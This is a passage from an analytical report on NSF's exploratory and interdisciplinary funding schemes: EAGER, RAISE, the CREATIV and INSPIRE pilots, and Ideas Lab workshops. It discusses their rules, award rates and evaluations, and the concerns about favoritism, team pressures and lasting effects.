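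After its fiscal 2021 digest, NSF published digests for fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2024, the last in September 2026. All of them cover years when EAGERs could not exceed $300,000, because NSF did not raise the limit until December 2025.

Like SGER, EAGER competes for money with well-reviewed work. In fiscal 2021, NSF declined nearly 1,500 proposals that were rated at least as high as the average funded proposal. Those proposals had requested $1.7 billion, 20 times the most that EAGER could have cost.

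#### What the award rate leaves out

NSF funded about three-quarters of EAGER proposals in most of these years, compared with 26% of all competitive proposals in fiscal 2021. As with SGER, the EAGER rate overstates an applicant's chances, because NSF does not count Concept Outlines as proposals and the figures therefore omit researchers whose outlines received a discouraging reply.

The overall rate for fiscal 2021 was pulled down by the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, which funded 33 of the 110 EAGER proposals it received, or 30%. The rest of NSF funded 250 of 265, or 94%, so an invitation there to submit a full proposal nearly always led to a grant. In fiscal 2017, however, the computing directorate, which covers AI, funded only 54% of its 239 EAGER proposals. By fiscal 2021 it was funding 92% of 64.

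The computing directorate made 533 EAGER awards over the five years, second only to engineering, which made 574. Between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2021, the annual number fell from 136 to 59 in computing and from 153 to 53 in engineering. EAGER's share of the computing directorate's awards fell from about 6% to about 3%.

In fiscal 2021, NSF decided 1,317 proposals, 3% of the total, without outside review. At most 375 of these were EAGER proposals. Most of the others were presumably for conferences, travel, planning and urgent research, which NSF may also approve internally.

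### Themed calls

NSF can also ask for exploratory work on a subject it chooses, often through a Dear Colleague Letter. This notice invites proposals on a theme through existing proposal types such as EAGER, so staff do not have to write a full solicitation. It typically describes the theme, lists the program officers to contact and gives instructions for sending a Concept Outline. The usual EAGER rules apply, including the limits on money and time and the need for an approval email.

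A themed call makes EAGER more like a small competition run by NSF staff. Program officers can compare several outlines on one subject instead of judging each as it arrives, and they can combine money from more than one program. The risk is also somewhat different, because staff have already decided that the subject deserves money and are mostly unsure which approach will work, whereas a researcher who sends an unsolicited outline may propose something nobody at the agency has thought of.

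NSF can also use EAGER this way within a full funding announcement. One of the August 2026 calls covers wave-based computing, which uses waves, such as light or sound, to calculate. According to a University of Kentucky summary for its researchers, the call has two tracks. Larger teams from several disciplines can apply for up to $2 million over four years, while NSF may fund exploratory approaches through EAGER. A researcher with an untested idea for a device can therefore ask for a small grant without competing against established teams with full research plans.

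A themed call can greatly increase applications, as NSF found with RAPID, which now offers up to $300,000 for one year of urgent research. After NSF asked for proposals on COVID-19, RAPID awards rose from 142 in fiscal 2019 to 869 in fiscal 2020, then fell to 118 the next year.

A themed call might also explain the outlier in the EAGER figures. The social sciences directorate received 18 EAGER proposals in fiscal 2020 and 110 in fiscal 2021. It may have advertised a subject and then had money for only about 30 projects, though Rissi does not give a reason for the increase. If so, EAGER's high award rate depends partly on how few people know that a program officer is interested.

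### Who gets a program officer's attention

EAGER may favor researchers who already know a program officer. Someone who has held NSF grants or served on its panels is likely to know which officers are open to unusual ideas and how to pitch to them. A newcomer may not know that EAGER exists. The problem is worst for experts from other fields, who are among the researchers EAGER is meant to attract but are least likely to know the right program officer.

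Researchers without contacts at NSF can still seek an EAGER, because anyone can send a Concept Outline, either through ProSPCT or to an officer whose address is on a program's web page. They also lose little by trying, since writing a short outline and getting a quick refusal takes much less time than writing a full proposal that a panel rejects months later. In ordinary review, too, NSF's reviewers normally know whose proposal they are reading and may give a familiar name the benefit of the doubt.

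This reply shows that anyone may ask, but not that officers consider every request equally. A program officer has to tell the researcher whether to submit a proposal, but the rules do not require the officer to give reasons. A busy officer can reasonably spend more time on an outline from someone whose work they know, and NSF's loss of staff in 2025 has probably made officers busier. By contrast, if an ordinary proposal meets the rules and fits the program, NSF has to review it and send the applicant the reviewers' comments, even if the applicant is little known.

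NSF's published figures don't show how much connections matter. Rissi breaks down all proposals by the lead researcher's gender, race, ethnicity, disability and previous experience with NSF, but breaks down EAGER only by directorate. To test the objection, one would need to know how many of the researchers who sent Concept Outlines, and how many of those who received approval, had held an NSF grant before. NSF could presumably collect much of this from ProSPCT, though not easily from outlines emailed to individual officers.

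The objection seems right that EAGER risks favoritism, but how much occurs is unknown. Sending every EAGER proposal to a panel would remove the advantage of knowing a program officer, but it would also remove the main reason for having EAGER. Themed calls are a milder remedy because everyone can see at the same time what staff want to fund. Brief written reasons for turning down an outline would also help outsiders, though writing them would take officers' time.

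### The 2026 plan for shorter grants

In his September 2026 open letter, Stone said NSF was expanding its short grants, building on EAGER and RAPID, with "applications of only a few pages and rapid funding decisions". He argued that researchers can often find out quickly and cheaply whether an exploratory idea is worth pursuing.

EAGER's project description is already only eight pages long, so "a few pages" would be a modest cut. The change would be much bigger if those few pages were the whole application or replaced the two-step process of outline and proposal. NSF would then be partly returning to the short applications of SGER's early years. Stone does not give a maximum sum for the new grants or say whether outside experts would review them.

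Faster decisions could matter more than shorter forms. In fiscal 2021, NSF decided 65% of its proposals within six months, down from 78% in fiscal 2012. An eight-month wait for approval would be more than twice as long as a three-month test. NSF's digest doesn't report decision times for EAGER separately, so it is unclear how much faster they already are than those for ordinary grants.

Some of the expansion began before the letter, with NSF's August funding calls, which included an EAGER track for wave-based computing. On October 8, NSF announced plans for further programs, but it does not appear to have issued a separate call for the shorter grants by early December 2026. A researcher who wants a small, quick grant for an untested idea still has to apply for an EAGER.

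### How far EAGER still differs from ordinary review

The formal requirements for outside review now differ little between EAGERs and ordinary proposals. Even on the stricter reading of the December 2025 rule, an ordinary proposal needs only one more outside reviewer than an EAGER.

In practice, a typical EAGER proposal probably still faces far fewer reviewers than an externally reviewed one. In fiscal 2021, externally reviewed proposals received an average of 4.0 written reviews from outside NSF, and about 92% of all proposals went to a panel. Many program officers will probably keep using panels to compare large numbers of proposals.

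The other differences between EAGER and ordinary grants have not changed. An EAGER applicant needs an invitation, while any eligible organization can submit an ordinary proposal to an open program without one. An ordinary grant can also be larger and last longer. Less is at stake in a mistaken EAGER award, so NSF has a good reason to require less advice before making one.

NSF may also make its ordinary grants more like EAGERs. Stone says the agency will try "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion an exceptional proposal that the panel as a whole might not support. An unusual idea could then win an ordinary grant because one person strongly believed in it, much as happens now with EAGERs. But the reviewer would be an outside expert, and the researcher would not need to win over a program officer before applying.

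## RAISE: interdisciplinary grants backed by two programs

NSF created RAISE in fiscal 2017 for research that does not fit within a single program. Applicants must persuade at least two program officers, compared with one for EAGER, and the grant can be two and a half times as large.

Such research can do badly in ordinary review even if no reviewer is especially cautious. For example, an ecologist and a computer scientist might want to identify insects by the sound of their wings. A computing panel may see a routine use of known algorithms, while an ecology panel may see unfamiliar equipment and little ecology, and both could be right. When NSF funds only about one proposal in five, a project that ranks in the top third of each field may get nothing from either, even if the combination could achieve something neither field could alone.

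NSF usually handles interdisciplinary proposals through co-review, in which two programs consider the same proposal and may share the cost. Co-review brings in expertise from both programs, but also more people who can object.

It is less clear whether reviewers are biased against interdisciplinary work. When NSF launched RAISE's forerunner in 2011, officials hoped the pilot would show whether the anecdotal evidence of bias was "real or perceived", according to Physics Today's *NSF invites CREATIV research proposals*.

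### Three conditions and two approvals

NSF's *Proposal Preparation Instructions*, the PAPPG chapter on preparing proposals, sets three conditions for RAISE. A project must meet all of them:

- The scientific advances lie largely outside any single program or discipline, so the project needs substantial money from more than one.
- The research promises "transformational advances".
- The possible discoveries lie where disciplines meet, and traditional review or co-review may not recognize them.

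The last condition excludes much interdisciplinary research, because a project does not qualify if two programs would fund it together after regular review. The applicant also has to explain why the project suits RAISE better than regular review. In effect, the applicant predicts that reviewers would misjudge the proposal, and NSF can test that prediction only by having them review it.

The researcher starts with a Concept Outline, as for an EAGER, but needs approval from at least two program officers, who may reply in a single email. The full proposal follows NSF's standard format, so its project description can run to 15 pages, compared with eight for an EAGER. NSF staff then review the proposal's merit internally, counting its interdisciplinary and transformative potential as part of its intellectual merit. The EAGER rules on consulting outside experts and on rejected proposals also apply.

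NSF's *Proposal Preparation Instructions* (2018) called for two officers in "intellectually distinct programs", who would decide whether to recommend funding the project jointly from those programs. The current rules don't include the requirement for distinct programs or the decision on joint funding. NSF probably still expects much the same, since a RAISE project must need money from more than one program or discipline, but two officers in closely related fields could now satisfy the wording more easily.

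Each RAISE proposal must come from a single organization. If researchers at two universities want to collaborate, one university applies and passes part of the money to the other. In an ordinary collaboration, each university can submit its own linked proposal and receive its own grant. Under the RAISE rule, NSF manages one award and holds one lead researcher responsible, but the second university depends on the first for its money.

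NSF can renew an EAGER after full external review, but it does not renew RAISE awards. A RAISE team that wants another full grant has to apply for a new one. That application will probably go to the kind of panel that NSF thought might not understand the team's work, but by then the team should have results to show.

### What $1 million buys

A RAISE award can be up to $1 million, including overhead, and last up to five years. The maximum award spread over five years is $200,000 a year, the same annual rate as a full-size EAGER. At an overhead rate of 55% on all direct costs, the researchers would have about $645,000 to spend, or $129,000 a year. Two laboratories that split this equally would each get about $65,000 a year, roughly enough for one graduate student.

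A team can instead request a shorter grant. Over three years, the same $645,000 would provide $215,000 a year, which could pay for a postdoctoral researcher in each laboratory and little else. Compared with EAGER, RAISE mainly lets researchers work for longer or hire more people for a shorter time. A RAISE grant is too small to support a large research center.

The $1 million limit dates from the start of RAISE's forerunner in late 2011. US consumer prices rose by a little over 40% between then and late 2025, so the limit would have to be about $1.4 million to buy as much as it did originally. In December 2025, NSF raised the limits for EAGER, urgent research and planning grants but left RAISE's unchanged.

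### CREATIV, the 2011 pilot

RAISE inherited most of its rules from CREATIV (Creative Research Awards for Transformative Interdisciplinary Ventures), which NSF announced in November 2011. CREATIV was the first part of INSPIRE (Integrated NSF Support Promoting Interdisciplinary Research and Education), an initiative of then-director Subra Suresh, who wanted to find promising research that traditional review might miss.

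NSF's *CREATIV*, the Dear Colleague Letter that opened the pilot, required written authorization from program directors in at least two intellectually distinct divisions or programs. Authorization meant only that the project might suit CREATIV and did not commit anyone to fund it. Awards could last five years and were limited to $800,000 if two programs paid and $1 million if three or more did, so RAISE allows more money for a project with only two backers. CREATIV also allowed renewal after external review.

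NSF defined "interdisciplinary" more carefully for CREATIV than it now does for RAISE. A CREATIV project had to integrate disciplines, not just add their contributions together. In the insect example, it would not be enough for the ecologist to collect recordings and the computer scientist to sort them. The project might qualify if the sounds led to a new way of studying insect behavior, or if the recordings required a new kind of algorithm. Applicants also had to say specifically what made the work potentially transformative. If they claimed to challenge conventional wisdom, for example, they had to identify that wisdom and explain how the project might overturn it.

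NSF expected to answer applicants within two to three months and usually explained its decision in writing. It also intended CREATIV, unlike EAGER, to fund more than the exploratory stage of a new idea.

### The rise and end of INSPIRE

In fiscal 2012, NSF made 40 CREATIV awards for almost $30 million, an average of a little under $750,000. Its central budget for cross-agency work supplied $12.4 million, about 43% of the total. The computing directorate contributed $3.8 million, the most of any directorate.

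The next year NSF renamed CREATIV "INSPIRE Track 1" and added two larger or more prestigious types of award. Track 2 offered up to $3 million over five years but included external review. The Director's INSPIRE Awards went to individual researchers. Program officers nominated candidates from the Track 1 applicants, and NSF's director chose the winners.

Applicants now had to begin with a letter of intent. NSF expected to resolve about 90% of inquiries without a full proposal and to fund most of the proposals it invited. If that forecast was right, fewer than one inquiry in ten led to a grant, a lower success rate than for ordinary proposals. But a letter of intent takes much less work than a full proposal, so a researcher could still reasonably try INSPIRE first.

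NSF planned to expand INSPIRE quickly. It requested $63 million for fiscal 2014, including $32 million from the central budget, and planned further increases through fiscal 2016. But in fiscal 2015 the central contribution was $10.9 million, less than in the first year, and for fiscal 2016 NSF planned only about 25 new awards of up to $1 million each.

In the *Integrative Activities (IA)* chapter of its fiscal 2017 budget request, NSF proposed to end INSPIRE's central funding because "dedicated funding is not necessary" to encourage the kind of projects it supported. The directorates would pay for them from their own programs, and NSF would create a new type of proposal, later named RAISE, based on many of INSPIRE's principles. The chapter also mentions two evaluations of INSPIRE, with final results due in September 2016. NSF therefore proposed ending the central funding before it had those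 results, though it may have seen interim findings.

A year later, NSF's *Integrative Activities (IA)* chapter for fiscal 2018 confirmed that the pilot had ended. NSF expected to use leftover INSPIRE money to help fund about five RAISE awards in fiscal 2017. That forecast excludes any RAISE awards that directorates made without central money. From fiscal 2018, directorates had to pay for all RAISE awards themselves.

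### Did INSPIRE fund bolder research?

NSF hired the research company Abt Associates to find out whether INSPIRE attracted and selected unusual projects. Bobronnikov (2017) described the results in *Evaluating a Grant Selection Process for NSF Inspire*, a presentation at a policy research conference. Her team compared INSPIRE grants with matched grants from NSF's interdisciplinary programs and from core programs that had funded projects jointly.

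The team recruited experts to score 50 brief summaries based on funded proposals from the two groups. At least one expert scored each summary without knowing which group it came from. The INSPIRE projects scored significantly higher for risk and originality. The two groups scored about the same for how interdisciplinary they were.

This is better evidence than the SGER evaluation because it has a comparison group and the experts did not know which grants were which. But the study is small, and if only one expert scored each summary, the result could depend heavily on that person's taste. The summaries may also have favored INSPIRE, because its applicants had to explain what conventional wisdom they challenged or which boundaries they would redraw. Equally bold applicants to ordinary programs might have played down the risk to reassure reviewers. Bobronnikov's abstract does not give the size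 of the difference in scores, so it is unclear how much riskier the INSPIRE projects were.

NSF created INSPIRE partly because it feared that ordinary review was missing research between fields, yet the comparison programs were already funding projects that experts rated about as interdisciplinary. INSPIRE seems instead to have added projects that were riskier and more original. Many of the comparison projects were also funded by more than one program, so joint funding alone probably does not explain that difference. Internal review, or the invitation to submit bold ideas, is a more likely cause.

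Abt also surveyed the lead researchers in both groups. INSPIRE grantees rated their own proposals as more original, riskier and more interdisciplinary than the comparison researchers rated theirs. These answers deserve less weight than the experts' scores because the grantees had already argued in writing that their work was transformative, and Abt Associates told them in the questionnaire, *Transformative and Interdisciplinary Research*, that it was part of an assessment of INSPIRE.

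Most INSPIRE grantees had not tried to fund their projects through traditional review, because they did not expect to succeed. The two groups had similar professional backgrounds and publication records, which led Bobronnikov to suggest that INSPIRE encouraged more innovative proposals. That seems plausible, since similar researchers may have submitted ideas to INSPIRE that they would not have sent to a panel. But it does not answer the question NSF had asked in 2011, because the grantees' low expectations do not show how panels would have treated their proposals. To find out, NSF would have had to send the same proposals to panels as well.

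The study also compared only funded projects, so it cannot separate program officers' choices from the ideas they received. If every INSPIRE applicant proposed something risky, officers could have picked the safest ideas and still ended up with a riskier set of grants than ordinary programs did. An evaluator would need to score the rejected ideas too.

Bobronnikov concludes that internal review "was effective in selecting high-risk, high-reward projects". Her results support the claim about risk but provide no evidence about rewards, because the experts judged the proposed research rather than its outcomes. NSF had planned to compare the outcomes of INSPIRE awards with those of other grants, and to set targets for how many high-risk projects should fail. Such targets would have addressed the gap in the SGER evaluation, which gave no failure rate.

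RAISE does not seem to have a published evaluation. NSF's online list of evaluations and studies includes none of RAISE, although its dated entries run from 2019 to September 2026, the period when one would most likely have appeared. The best evidence about RAISE therefore comes from its predecessor, INSPIRE, which had central funding and slightly different rules. The list has no study of INSPIRE's outcomes either.

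### Themed calls in quantum science

CREATIV was open to every subject NSF supports, with no preferred topics. NSF has since also used RAISE for themed calls. In 2018, it issued two Dear Colleague Letters inviting RAISE proposals in quantum science, one on quantum systems and one on hardware for quantum communication. Such work often needs several disciplines. For example, a device that sends information using single particles of light may require physicists to design the experiment, materials scientists to make the components and engineers to assemble them.

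A themed call makes it much easier to find two willing program officers, because the programs can agree on the subject and set money aside before anyone applies. But such a call fits less well with the condition that ordinary review might overlook the research. Quantum science was already a national priority in 2018, so panels were unlikely to dismiss the subject, though they could still have undervalued particular combinations of fields. NSF later ran the quantum systems theme as a full competition with outside review. RAISE may have been useful there mostly as a quick way to start funding a field while NSF prepared a larger program.

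### Should two officers have to agree?

Requiring two officers is a useful safeguard for a grant of up to $1 million that may have no outside reviewers. The second officer can catch problems outside the first one's field, such as an old algorithm that an ecologist may not recognize as old. A second officer also makes favoritism harder, because a researcher cannot get the grant through a good relationship with one person.

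The drawback is that either officer can stop the project. Suppose each officer would support 30% of the outlines they receive, and they decide independently. A researcher who approaches two officers has only a 9% chance of winning over both. If a first officer who likes the outline will ask up to five colleagues to join, the overall chance rises to about 25%. Real officers' opinions are probably related, since some ideas are better than others, but a project's chances can still depend heavily on having one officer who is willing to look for a partner.

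That officer may have little reason to make the effort, because a RAISE project uses money from the officer's own program partly for work in another field. Each officer can reasonably think that the other program should take the lead, and then neither does. NSF recognized a version of this problem when it designed INSPIRE. It described pressure on officers toward "safe, conventional, disciplinary choices" and offered central money as an incentive to resist it.

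In fiscal 2012, the average INSPIRE award cost about $730,000, of which the central budget paid about $310,000. Two programs splitting the rest equally would each have paid about $210,000. Without the central money, each would have paid about $365,000, or roughly 75% more. When NSF replaced INSPIRE with RAISE, it kept the requirement for two approvals but removed the money that had made the second approval easier to get.

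The quantum calls show that officers can support such projects without a dedicated fund, as NSF argued, but those calls had organized backing from the start. A researcher with an unsolicited idea has to find two officers who will each give up part of a program's budget for it, and at this stage a project is most likely to be left without an officer to support it. Bringing back a small central contribution would reduce this risk while keeping the second officer's check on quality.

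## Ideas Labs: workshops that form teams and proposals

An Ideas Lab starts with a problem that NSF has chosen, rather than with a researcher's idea as EAGER and RAISE do. The agency invites roughly 20 to 35 people to work on the problem together and sets money aside for the best projects they draft. Participants don't need a program officer's support first, as they would for EAGER or RAISE, but they can apply only when NSF announces a lab on a suitable subject. A researcher with an untested idea about AI alignment, for example, can send NSF a Concept Outline for either of those programs at any time but would have to wait for a relevant Ideas Lab.

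### The British sandpit

The Ideas Lab format comes from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a government agency that funds university research. Collins, Kearney and Maddison explain in *The Ideas Lab Concept, Assembling the Tree of Life, and AVAToL* (2013) that researchers in many mature fields kept to their own communities, while transformative work seemed to come more often from combining disciplines. EPSRC called its workshops sandpits and held the first, on angiogenesis (the growth of new blood vessels), in Dundee, Scotland, in December 2003. A participant recalled in a letter to Times Higher Education that the word "matrix" had several meanings there, including a mathematical array, the material around living cells and a style of management.

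A sandpit lasts five days and has 20 to 30 participants. A director from a university or business leads it, and expert mentors question and advise the teams. Professional facilitators plan the activities, which can include drawing cartoon strips or learning to play an instrument. EPSRC's guide for applicants, *Sandpits*, says the director and mentors cannot receive research money from the event, so they can act as impartial referees. At the end they rank the projects, taking the whole group's feedback into account, and recommend to EPSRC which ones to fund. *Welcome to the IDEAS Factory* (2021), an EPSRC brochure about the program's early projects, says instead that the group itself makes the final funding decision. Either way, a team can finish the week with a decision on its project or very close to one.

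At a sandpit on gun crime in September 2005, researchers from four English universities formed a team that worked with London's police on a portable microwave detector for concealed gun barrels. The team filed for a patent within a year. Another team designed home sensors to detect changes in psychiatric patients' behavior and warn the patients or their doctors. Two of its members worked at the University of Southampton but had not known of each other's research before the sandpit. EPSRC picked these projects for a promotional brochure, so they don't show what sandpits usually produce.

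Corbyn reported in *'Sandpits' bring out worst in 'infantilised' researchers* (2009) that EPSRC had held about 25 sandpits by July 2009, typically with up to £1 million to award at each. That year NSF and EPSRC held a joint workshop on synthetic biology, the design of new biological systems. NSF staff thought the British name would not suit Americans, who call a sandpit a sandbox, so they chose "Ideas Lab". NSF held two more workshops in 2010, on biological imaging and photosynthesis.

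### NSF's four stages

NSF begins an Ideas Lab by recruiting two panels of experts on the subject. A selection panel advises on whom to invite, and an Ideas Lab panel assesses the projects participants develop. Panelists may not receive research funding through the lab or collaborate on its projects. This rule prevents a conflict of interest but also keeps some well-qualified people from working on the ideas.

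In the second stage, NSF publishes a call for participants. People apply individually, with a description of no more than two pages, and do not need a finished project. They describe their expertise, interest in the subject, experience of teamwork, creativity and willingness to take risks. NSF's *Ideas Lab* (2023), a call for a workshop on personalized engineering education, gave applicants 100 words to explain how they deal with conflict when adapting their ideas to a group's. Such answers are easy to write and hard to check, but they let NSF consider whether someone will listen to other people, which matters more when strangers have to write a proposal together.

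The workshop is the third stage. Facilitators help the participants form teams and develop ideas, and the participants and panelists typically comment anonymously on the projects as they take shape. NSF calls this real-time peer review. A team can respond to an objection the same day, whereas an ordinary applicant may not hear of it until NSF has rejected the proposal. When the workshop ends, the panel gives NSF an advisory consensus report that evaluates each project. Within seven to 14 days, program officers decide, with the division director's agreement, whether to invite all, some or none of the teams to submit full proposals.

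Invited teams then have two months to write a full proposal in the standard format. Program officers review it in the fourth stage, together with the Ideas Lab panelists and other outside reviewers "as appropriate". To renew its award, a team must submit another full proposal for external review.

An Ideas Lab keeps outside review but moves much of it earlier. Experts help choose the participants, criticize ideas that are still changing and then judge the resulting proposals, whereas in an ordinary competition they first see a project after the applicants have settled the team, methods and budget. A funded project may go through more rounds of outside criticism than an ordinary one, though often from the same few people.

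The main weakness is that these reviewers are less independent. By the time panelists read a full proposal, they may have spent several days helping to improve it. They understand it better than a stranger would, but they may also want it to succeed, even though NSF's rules bar them from sharing in the money. A reviewer who had not attended the workshop would be a useful check, and NSF allows program officers to add one but does not require it.

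### From call to awards: the Tree of Life lab

In 2011, NSF held an Ideas Lab on the tree of life, the evolutionary family tree of all organisms. Collins and two colleagues described the lab from beginning to end. Two of the three were NSF program officers and the other was a mentor at the lab, so they knew the process well but were not neutral observers.

NSF had been funding research on the tree of life for about a decade, but most projects covered separate branches and collected data that were hard to combine. In fiscal 2009 the agency asked for more ambitious proposals and removed its limit of $3 million per project. Some of the new proposals were unlike the earlier projects, but program officers concluded that the boldest ones would probably do poorly in ordinary review, so they suggested an Ideas Lab called AVAToL (Assembling, Visualizing, and Analyzing the Tree of Life).

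NSF published the call in March 2011 and received 72 applications, including some from graphic artists and musicians. Five mentors, one of them a mathematician from outside the field, ranked the applicants. An organizational psychologist looked in the applications for signs that people would work well in a creative group. Program officers then chose 25 people. The mentors later advised the teams and reviewed their proposals, so this lab lacked the separate selection panel described in NSF's current rules.

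The participants met for five days in August at a conference center in Lake Placid, New York. They drew the field's problems as countries on a long wall map and discussed what each country might export to the others. They also made mock front pages announcing the breakthroughs they hoped for. Three speakers NSF had invited as "provocateurs" challenged their assumptions. Groups formed around a problem, broke up by design and formed again with different members. Most had settled by midweek. Mentors and other participants left anonymous comments on sticky notes, which teams could also use to gauge enthusiasm for their projects.

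On the last day, each team presented its project and submitted a short proposal, and the mentors discussed the proposals that afternoon. Within two weeks, NSF invited three teams to submit full proposals. It funded all three in fiscal 2012, so the competition had effectively taken place at the workshop. Collins and colleagues do not report how many teams submitted short proposals, so the success rate at that stage is unknown.

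The three awards came to $13 million, according to the Natural Science Collections Alliance's *NSF Awards $13 Million for Assembling the Tree of Life*. The teams, which had formed within a week, received an average of about $4.3 million each, more than ten times the current maximum for an EAGER and more than four times the maximum for a RAISE.

One team, Open Tree of Life, set out to build a first-draft tree of all 1.8 million named species and software to keep it current. A second, Next Generation Phenomics, planned to use computer vision and language processing to collect data on organisms' physical traits. This team had grown well beyond the size of a workshop group by June 2013, when *Next-generation phenomics for the Tree of Life* (Burleigh, Alphonse and colleagues, 2013) described the project and listed 28 authors. The third team developed software for analyzing evolutionary data. Its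 own account, *Arbor*, lists four biologists and two computer scientists, supported by a team of programmers. One of the biologists, Robert Thacker, also co-wrote the phenomics paper.

Open Tree of Life became a prominent resource, but it depends on other scientists to deposit their evolutionary trees in public archives. *Embracing heterogeneity*, a 2019 review of the field, reports that until recently they had done so in only about 17% of cases. The project has still done well. Program officers expected ordinary reviewers to resist ideas of this kind, though NSF did not test that expectation.

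### The Origins lab and how bold its projects were

In September 2016, NSF and NASA held an Ideas Lab in Maryland on the origin and early evolution of life. *Assessment of the 2016 Origins IdeasLab* (Freeland, 2019) collected attendees' views about one and a half to two years later. Twelve attended a feedback workshop and others gave interviews. The assessment drew on the five mentors, the six funding officers, nine of the 29 participants and two of the four facilitators.

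The assessment is more useful for identifying problems than for measuring how common they were. Fewer than a third of the participants responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the event. The assessment also had no comparison group, and Freeland had managed the grant that paid for the participants to attend. The evidence from Britain is even weaker. EPSRC quotes an independent panel that found a "universally positive impact for those attending" sandpits, but doesn't explain how the panel reached that conclusion.

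The Origins lab led to five projects worth $8.9 million, two funded by NSF and three by NASA. One concerns whether evolution could occur in liquids other than water. The awards list 21 researchers. If all of them attended the workshop, about 70% of the participants received funding, although the organizers had already chosen them from a larger pool. The process was not especially quick. The organizers invited applications about three months before the workshop, and the NSF projects started in July 2017, roughly 13 months after the call.

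Funding officers described some of the proposals as radically new, and the facilitators thought a normal review process would probably not have funded them. Both groups had helped to run the event, so their opinions are weak evidence. A more direct test came when one proposal was not ready in time for the lab's funding cycle and went through traditional review instead. According to one organizer, the reviewers criticized its risk-taking and its bold new paradigm, both of which the lab had encouraged.

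This could happen because ordinary reviewers are too cautious, or because the workshop made its participants too enthusiastic about a poor idea. One proposal isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A blind comparison like the one NSF commissioned for INSPIRE would be much more informative.

### How the group shapes the ideas

Some academics object to the idea of managing creativity. Thomas Docherty, a professor of English at the University of Warwick, told Corbyn that interdisciplinary thought does not happen "in a managed fashion" and that calling the workshops "sandpits" treats researchers like noisy children. Another researcher said a friend had compared them to reality television, with scholars fighting over who would take home the money. Susan Morrell, who ran the program at EPSRC, replied that nobody had to attend, that facilitators limited the competition and that the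 results had been excellent.

Winfield (2009), in *Exhilarating, not the pits*, added that Docherty had never attended a sandpit and that the second critic was apparently repeating someone else's story. Winfield found the experience exhilarating, though he also came away with a project on whether robots that imitate one another could develop a culture. Morrell's reply adequately answers Docherty's complaint, since researchers who dislike sandpits can apply for ordinary grants. The complaint about competition is harder to dismiss, because people who attended Ideas Labs, and even some who ran them, described similar pressures.

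Collins and colleagues acknowledge that a participant who does not join a team has no chance of funding and no reason to stay. People may therefore join a project that doesn't suit them, and teams find it hard to turn them away politely. A team may discover only in the last two days that its members cannot work together. Senior researchers with strong personalities may steer a team back toward conventional research. People have time to sort out such problems or leave when a collaboration develops over months.

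At the Origins lab, participants worried about being "left out in the cold" if their only project failed, so many of them joined several. Of the 21 researchers named in the awards, eight are on more than one project and two are on three. Some may have had skills that several teams needed, but a funding officer told Freeland that people had spread themselves too thin. Some established researchers pushed less experienced colleagues to lead projects before they felt ready. One participant ended up leading what they called "someone else's total idea". Another was dropped from a team before it submitted its proposal and never understood why.

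The organizers of these labs tried to counter such pressures in several ways. Facilitators at the Tree of Life lab broke up early groups so that people would not commit too soon, and anonymous comments allowed junior researchers to criticize senior ones. In its 2023 call, NSF let each person lead or co-lead only one proposal, so no one could lead several as insurance, but participants could still join any number in lesser roles.

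The Origins organizers also favored younger scientists who were open to collaboration over eminent ones, and several participants said the absence of big names had helped new ideas. But some participants knew too little about the field's history, including work that other grants had already funded.

The mentors had a strong influence too. One participant concluded that the best way to produce a fundable proposal was to follow the mentors' feedback "even if you didn't agree with it". If other participants thought the same, the projects may partly reflect the tastes of five people. Ordinary proposals also reflect what applicants think a panel will like, but those applicants have to guess what that is.

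None of the Origins mentors had realized that they would become a formal review panel midway through the week. The funding agencies expected this change but had not told the facilitators about it either. One mentor thought that not knowing might have helped relationships early in the week, but others felt misled, and one would not consider doing it again. Another regretted being shut out of projects they had helped create. The facilitators suggested telling mentors from the start that their job includes peer review. That would prevent the surprise, but mentors still couldn't work on the ideas they judged.

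### Who can take part

EPSRC requires participants to stay at the residential workshop for all five days, because the teams keep changing and evaluation continues throughout. This probably excludes some people who care for children or relatives, or who cannot leave their teaching for a week. Freeland's assessment cannot show how many, because it collected answers only from people who had attended. NSF reduced the burden in its 2023 call by planning three days in person followed by online meetings, and it offered to pay for travel, accommodation and meals.

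Researchers at smaller institutions can have trouble staffing a project even after they win funding. One Origins participant could not move a graduate student from teaching to research without finding a replacement, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows when the money will arrive. The participant asked for more time or support for people at such institutions.

Women were underrepresented at the Origins lab, and one interviewee counted only one or two people of color. A female participant said two men had "talked over me constantly". Most of those asked thought the group was as diverse as one could expect from the field, though many wanted the organizers to do more. Facilitators and mentors tried to draw out quiet participants. The funding officers deliberately kept their distance from the teams and relied on mentors to tell them if someone was being pushed aside, which one officer admitted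 was difficult.

The organizers also missed an opportunity before the workshop began. Freeland had made specific commitments to demographic inclusivity in the application for the grant that paid for participants to attend, but then learned that he would have no part in choosing them.

### Whether the collaborations last

When Freeland's team asked about the Origins lab's benefits, participants mentioned their new network of colleagues more often than the funding. Many had stayed in touch, and some on funded teams expected to keep working together after their grants ended. But others complained that the organizers had not kept up the momentum after the workshop. One was surprised that nobody had told the group which projects had won. A funding officer thought that much now depended on a research network that would include all the participants, not just those with grants.

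Better evidence comes from *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention*, in which University at Buffalo researchers randomly assigned 95 early-career medical scientists to attend a five-day "Innovation Lab" or continue their usual work. The labs, held in 2017 and 2018, followed much the same format as NSF's. KnowInnovation, the company that ran them, had also run the Tree of Life and Origins labs, and one of the study's authors worked for the company.

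The participants formed 12 teams, and at the end of the week 77% of respondents agreed that the lab had met its goal of creating new collaborations across disciplines. Their ratings fell over the following year. To see whether the labs had a wider effect, the researchers counted each person's coauthors in the 18 months before and after. The number grew in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Attitudes to collaboration did not clearly differ either, though both groups' scores had started so high that they had little room to improve.

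The lab group reported submitting more grant applications than the control group in the following year. But the researchers counted missing answers as zero, and more of the control group had stopped responding, which would make the lab look more effective than it was. Among the 54 people with complete data, lab attendees submitted an average of 3.4 applications and the others 2.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

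The trial is a much stronger test than interviews with willing participants, and it found little lasting effect. However, it was too small to detect modest benefits, and it measured people's general habits of collaboration, not the quality of the projects. Teams in the trial could win at most $4,000 each in pilot money, while the Tree of Life teams shared $13 million. Substantial dedicated funding might help such collaborations survive, according to the trial's report. If so, NSF's grants do more than the shared week to keep teams together, and participants who leave an Ideas Lab without a grant may gain little beyond new acquaintances.

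## The Convergence Accelerator and X-Labs: team funding in phases

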